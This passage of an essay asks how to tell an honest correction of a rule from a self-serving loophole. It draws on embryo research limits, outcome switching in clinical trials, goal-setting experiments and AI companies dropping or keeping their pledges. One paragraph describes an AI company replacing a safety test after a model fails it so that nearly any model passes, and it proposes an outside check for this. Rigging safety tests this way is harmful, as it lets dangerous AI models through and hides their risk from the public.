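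Critics can fairly say that scientists accepted a limit before they could reach it and moved it once they did. The original reason for the limit had not changed, since the primitive streak still appears at about the same time.

Defenders of the change reply that the rule was never a moral dogma. When the Warnock Committee chose day 14, nobody could learn anything by studying embryos past that point, so the limit blocked no useful research. By 2021, keeping the limit meant giving up possible medical benefits. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* describes hopes that studying embryos between days 14 and 28 could help prevent miscarriages and developmental defects. British researchers had also examined rare embryos from days 16 to 19 and found that nerve cells had not yet begun to form, which eases the worry that an embryo of that age could feel anything.

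The way the society made the change also counts in its favor. At least according to every published report, researchers who came close to the limit destroyed their embryos before reaching it. They argued for a new rule instead of breaking the old one. The debate lasted about five years, and the society announced its decision. According to the *Survey of Japanese researchers and the public*, the society's guidelines allow longer experiments only where local rules permit them, the public supports them, and specialized scientific and ethical reviewers approve. Several countries had put the 14-day limit into law, and the society could not change those laws.

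The society's members do stand to gain from longer experiments, and it did not set a new limit, such as 28 days, that might one day restrain them. Some scholars wanted to keep the old rule until wider society had agreed on a replacement, because the rule's authority came from political agreement as much as from biology. Agreeing on a replacement first seems better, although countries that still have the old rule in law can do that anyway.

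On balance, this revision looks more like a correction than a loophole, but it also shows that following a rule for years proves little if doing so required no sacrifice. Keeping a promise about AI models that nobody can build yet also proves little. For more than two years, for example, Anthropic kept its commitment to pause without ever having to pause.

### Undeclared changes in clinical trials

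Medicine has something closer to a count of how often revision serves the reviser. Before a clinical trial starts, researchers are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths or blood pressure. Otherwise they could measure many outcomes and report only the ones that turned out well. If a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of appearing to work on any one outcome, and a trial measures 12 unrelated outcomes, the drug has a 46 percent chance of appearing to work on at least one.

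*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The team compared the outcomes reported in each article with those the researchers had registered or put in a protocol beforehand. All five journals endorsed guidelines that allow researchers to change outcomes if they say so and explain why, so the team counted declared changes as correct.

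Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies. The researchers correctly reported 76 percent of their planned main outcomes and 55 percent of their secondary ones. They added 365 new outcomes without saying so, more than five per trial, and declared only about 14 percent of all the outcomes they added.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter they received. Some editors seemed not to understand that the guidelines allowed changes if the authors declared them. So a public rule, a dated record and an expert editor were not enough to get most changes disclosed.

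These figures show that people often depart from their plans without saying so, but not that they do it to help themselves. The team deliberately did not judge anyone's motives, and some of the omissions were probably carelessness. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that comes closer to showing how often the changes are self-serving. In eight of the studies it covered, investigators had checked whether switching outcomes made results look better, and they found that it favored statistically significant results in half the trials. The reviewers thought the true share was higher, because they often couldn't see every outcome the researchers had measured.

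Half is a lot, but it also means that many switches gave the researchers no visible advantage. It is probably the most useful number available to someone deciding how far to trust her own revisions, even though a researcher choosing outcomes differs in many ways from a person choosing a job.

Psychologists have a similar record with preregistration, in which they file a study's hypotheses and methods in advance. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don’t Go According to Plan* describes a Dutch team that examined 459 preregistered studies and found that more than half of the articles had added or dropped hypotheses. Belgian researchers found that all but two of 23 papers in one journal departed from their plans, and only one disclosed every departure.

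### When departing from a plan is justified

Many of those psychologists may have been right to change their plans. *When and how to deviate from a preregistration* (Lakens, 2024) discusses several situations in which researchers might need to do so, including missing information and assumptions that turn out to be wrong. The methodologist Daniël Lakens argues that a departure can make a study better or worse, depending on how it affects the severity of the test. A severe test is one that would probably show a claim to be false if the claim were false.

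Suppose a team testing a drug planned to measure blood pressure with a device that turns out to be faulty. Switching to a working device before seeing any results improves the test. But if the team discards the readings only after the drug appears to fail, and would have kept them had it appeared to work, the drug could hardly have failed the test. In both cases, the team could truthfully explain the change by saying that the device was faulty.

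An AI company that replaces a safety test can ask whether the new test would still stop a dangerous model. If it would, the company has corrected its rule. If almost any model would pass, and the company chose the new test after a model failed the old one, it has evaded the rule. Outsiders can sometimes check by running the new test on an older model that everyone agrees is dangerous in the relevant way.

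Lakens's standard is better than counting departures because it doesn't penalize people for learning. But applying it requires knowing what the reviser had seen before making the change, so it depends on disclosure. *Best Laid Plans*, a guide for psychologists, similarly concludes that preregistration can still be valuable when researchers deviate, provided that they document the deviations well.

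### Strict goals with a few costly exceptions

Allowing no exceptions at all, as these records might lead someone to do, has a drawback. Marissa Sharif and Suzanne Shu, who study how people pursue goals, have found that people who break a strict goal once often give up on it. In an older experiment that they cite, dieters who believed they had just eaten something high in calories then ate more ice cream than dieters who believed they hadn't, although both groups had eaten the same number of calories.

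In *Nudging persistence after failure through emergency reserves*, Sharif and Shu (2019) tested a remedy on students and staff at an American university. After a week of normal walking, they gave each person a daily target 20 percent above that person's average. They then randomly assigned 273 people to four kinds of weekly goal and followed them for four weeks. Some people had "emergency skips" they could use to cover a missed day.

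| Goal | Days per week on target | Chance of hitting the target the day after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days a week | 2.8 | 37% |
| Five days a week | 3.1 | 44% |
| Seven days, with two skips each week | 4.0 | 55% |
| Seven days, with eight skips over the four weeks | 3.8 | 48% |

A goal of walking seven days with two skips requires the same amount of walking as a goal of five days, but people with the skips did better. They seem to have aimed for seven days and tried to save their skips. After missing a day, they were more likely than others to recover the next day, but only if they had used a skip.

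In a second experiment, 1,206 people played online word-search games, and the experimenters made some of them fail the second game. Among people with a strict goal, those who failed tried 1.5 more games on average, compared with 2.0 for those who succeeded. People who had one emergency point tried about 2.0 more whether or not they failed. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Case for Building Wiggle Room into Goals* describes an earlier test in which 601 people looked for differences between two pictures. People with an emergency point kept looking longer than people who had to pass every round, apparently because they didn't want to use up the point.

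This is fairly good evidence that a few exceptions can strengthen a rule, and it counts against the view that people should never make any. But the exceptions worked under conditions where the experimenters fixed their number in advance and using one felt like a small loss. *Designing More Effective Goals by Using Emergency Reserves* (Sharif and Shu, 2016), an earlier account of the walking study, reports that the flexible monthly skips beat the strict goal only among people with higher self-control, while the weekly skips, which expired if unused, helped people at every level of self-control. Mulloy, unlike the participants, could waive his constraint as often as he liked and lost nothing by doing so.

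The experiments also differ from decisions in AI safety. Walking an extra mile is easier than turning down $450,000 a year, and nobody offered the walkers money to skip a walk. The walkers were trying to do more of something good, whereas a researcher who avoids capabilities work is trying not to do something harmful. Skipping a walk also hurts nobody else. Sharif told Knowledge at Wharton that the best size for a reserve was still a question for future research.

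A researcher could borrow the design for small matters. She might allow herself one week a year of work that her rule forbids, such as helping a friend fix a training program, and unused weeks wouldn't carry over. Helping the friend would then use up her exception for the year instead of breaking her rule, so she would be less likely to decide that she had already broken it and might as well take the job. The design doesn't suit exceptions that would do serious harm even once, such as publishing a hazardous idea.

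### What AI companies did with other pledges

AI companies have also made promises outside their safety frameworks, including several about the military or foreign governments. These cases show what companies do when a simple pledge conflicts with a contract or an investment.

Google made its pledge in 2018, after an outcry over Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense. According to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), Google did not renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems. The pledge therefore meant giving up business from the start, and Google kept it for more than six years. Google published new principles on February 4, 2025, and Fortune (2025) noted that they omitted the wording on weapons and surveillance.

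Two Google executives announced the change in a post, *Responsible AI*, writing that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead its development amid global competition. Google replaced a rule with case-by-case judgments of whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. The post never mentions the weapons pledge, so a reader who didn't know the old principles would not learn that Google had dropped anything.

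Five months later, the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In May 2026, Google was one of eight companies with agreements to provide AI on classified networks (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*). Alex Turner, a researcher who had tried to stop Google from signing, resigned. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he writes that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, insisted that the principles "haven't changed."

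Google's argument about democracies may be right. But military demand was the reason for the 2018 pledge, so more military demand is a poor reason for dropping it. Increased rivalry with other countries since 2018 is a better reason, though the post doesn't explain why that rivalry should matter for surveillance.

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare." The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that an unannounced rewrite kept the ban on weapons but removed the ban on military uses. A spokesperson first said that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. In a later email, the spokesperson said that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

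The old wording was probably too broad, since it would have stopped an army from using ChatGPT to process paperwork. OpenAI could have fixed that by permitting administrative work and cyber defense. Instead it removed the whole ban, which allowed far more than its examples required. It had no large military contract at the time, but it was considering a project that the old rule seemed to forbid. By 2026, the Pentagon wanted more than help with paperwork. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates."

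Anthropic's decision to seek Gulf investment revised a practice more than a published rule. In 2024 it had turned down Saudi money, citing national security. In July 2025 WIRED obtained a message in which Dario Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and that he wasn't happy about it. But he thought that staying at the frontier would be much harder without the region's money, and that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He wanted the investors to have no control over the company.

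Amodei was unusually frank about the tradeoff, at least with his staff. But he made the change mainly because the old practice had become expensive, and outsiders learned about it from a leak.

In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic publicly refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had demanded the change because it wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. After the refusal, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened the company's business with the government and its contractors, and Anthropic sued.

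| Rule | What the company did | Was the rule already a burden? | Did the company announce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance | Dropped it in 2025 | Yes, since 2018 | It announced new principles but did not mention the pledge |
| OpenAI's ban on military use | Dropped it in 2024 | Probably, because of the DARPA project | No |
| Anthropic's avoidance of Gulf money | Dropped it in 2025 | Yes, it needed capital | Only to employees |
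| Anthropic's two limits on military use | Kept them in 2026 | Yes, the Pentagon threatened its business | Yes |

Anthropic refused the Pentagon in the same week that it dropped its commitment to pause, so the company's character can't explain both decisions. The rules differed in what they required. Anthropic could follow the two military limits by saying no, while the pause might have stopped its main business for years. The refusal may also have helped it with customers and employees, which would have offset some of its losses. This one refusal shows that a company can keep a clear rule under heavy pressure, but not that Anthropic would keep a rule no matter what it had to give up.

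Three of the four cases ended with a company dropping its rule, but they don't show how often this happens, because journalists are much more likely to report a broken pledge than one a company quietly keeps. The table also leaves out rules that companies tightened. Someone could get a better estimate by applying COMPare's method to every version of every developer's safety framework, including the ones Zhu collected. They would record whether each change loosened or tightened the rule, whether the developer declared it, and what the developer had to gain.

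### Telling a correction from a loophole

People left to themselves often change rules to their own advantage, but the records don't suggest that they always do. Several signs can help an observer judge a particular change, and some have much better evidence than others.

Failure to announce a change is the warning sign with the most evidence behind it. Most changes in COMPare's trials were undeclared, and where investigators could check, about half of the switched outcomes made the results look better. Unannounced changes are also harder to correct, because people don't know to object. They justify a closer look but don't prove a bad motive, since careless people also fail to announce changes. A company should publish its new text and also say what it has removed. Google's post published the new text but didn't say what had been removed.

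Repeated exceptions for the same unsolved problem are another bad sign. Mulloy's seven waivers are the clearest example, and Sharif and Shu's experiments suggest that exceptions do less damage when people limit their number beforehand. The evidence is moderate because it comes from one disaster and experiments on walking and word games. An observer can easily check for this sign by counting the exceptions and asking what the company has fixed since the first one.

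A change is also suspicious when the only people who approve it are those who gain from it. This was true of nearly every trial in COMPare's sample and of the three companies that dropped their pledges. But insiders approve most good revisions too, so this sign is mainly useful for finding where an outside check is missing. The stem cell society had an interest in loosening the 14-day rule, but it still left the final decision to national laws and independent reviewers.

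A change can go further than its reason requires, as OpenAI's did when it deleted its whole military ban. Lakens's idea of severity supports a similar test of whether the new rule could still stop the reviser from doing something harmful. The argument for this test is sound, and it is probably the most informative of the signs, but it rests on logic and a few cases. Holton's question about whether the reviser knew of the reason when making the rule also rests on logic and a few cases. It counts against Google's appeal to military needs and in favor of the embryologists' new findings about nerve cells, but nobody has measured how often it gives the right answer.

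Critics most often cite timing as a sign that a revision is self-serving, but timing alone is weak evidence. People have little reason to reconsider a rule that doesn't constrain them, so honest revisions also tend to come after a rule has become a burden. Suppose 90 percent of self-serving revisions and 70 percent of honest ones come after that point. An observer who initially gave a revision a 50 percent chance of being self-serving should raise that to only 56 percent on learning that the rule had become a burden first. Timing is stronger evidence when the revision comes just before the action it permits, as with a waiver signed less than a week before a launch.

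A revision that also takes something away from the reviser is reassuring. The researcher's new rule on capabilities work lets her take a safety job at a frontier company, which she may have wanted. It also forbids her from raising money for one, which her old rule allowed. If she has just turned down a well-paid fundraising job because of the new rule, Maria and Tom have some reason to believe that she didn't write the rule for her own convenience.
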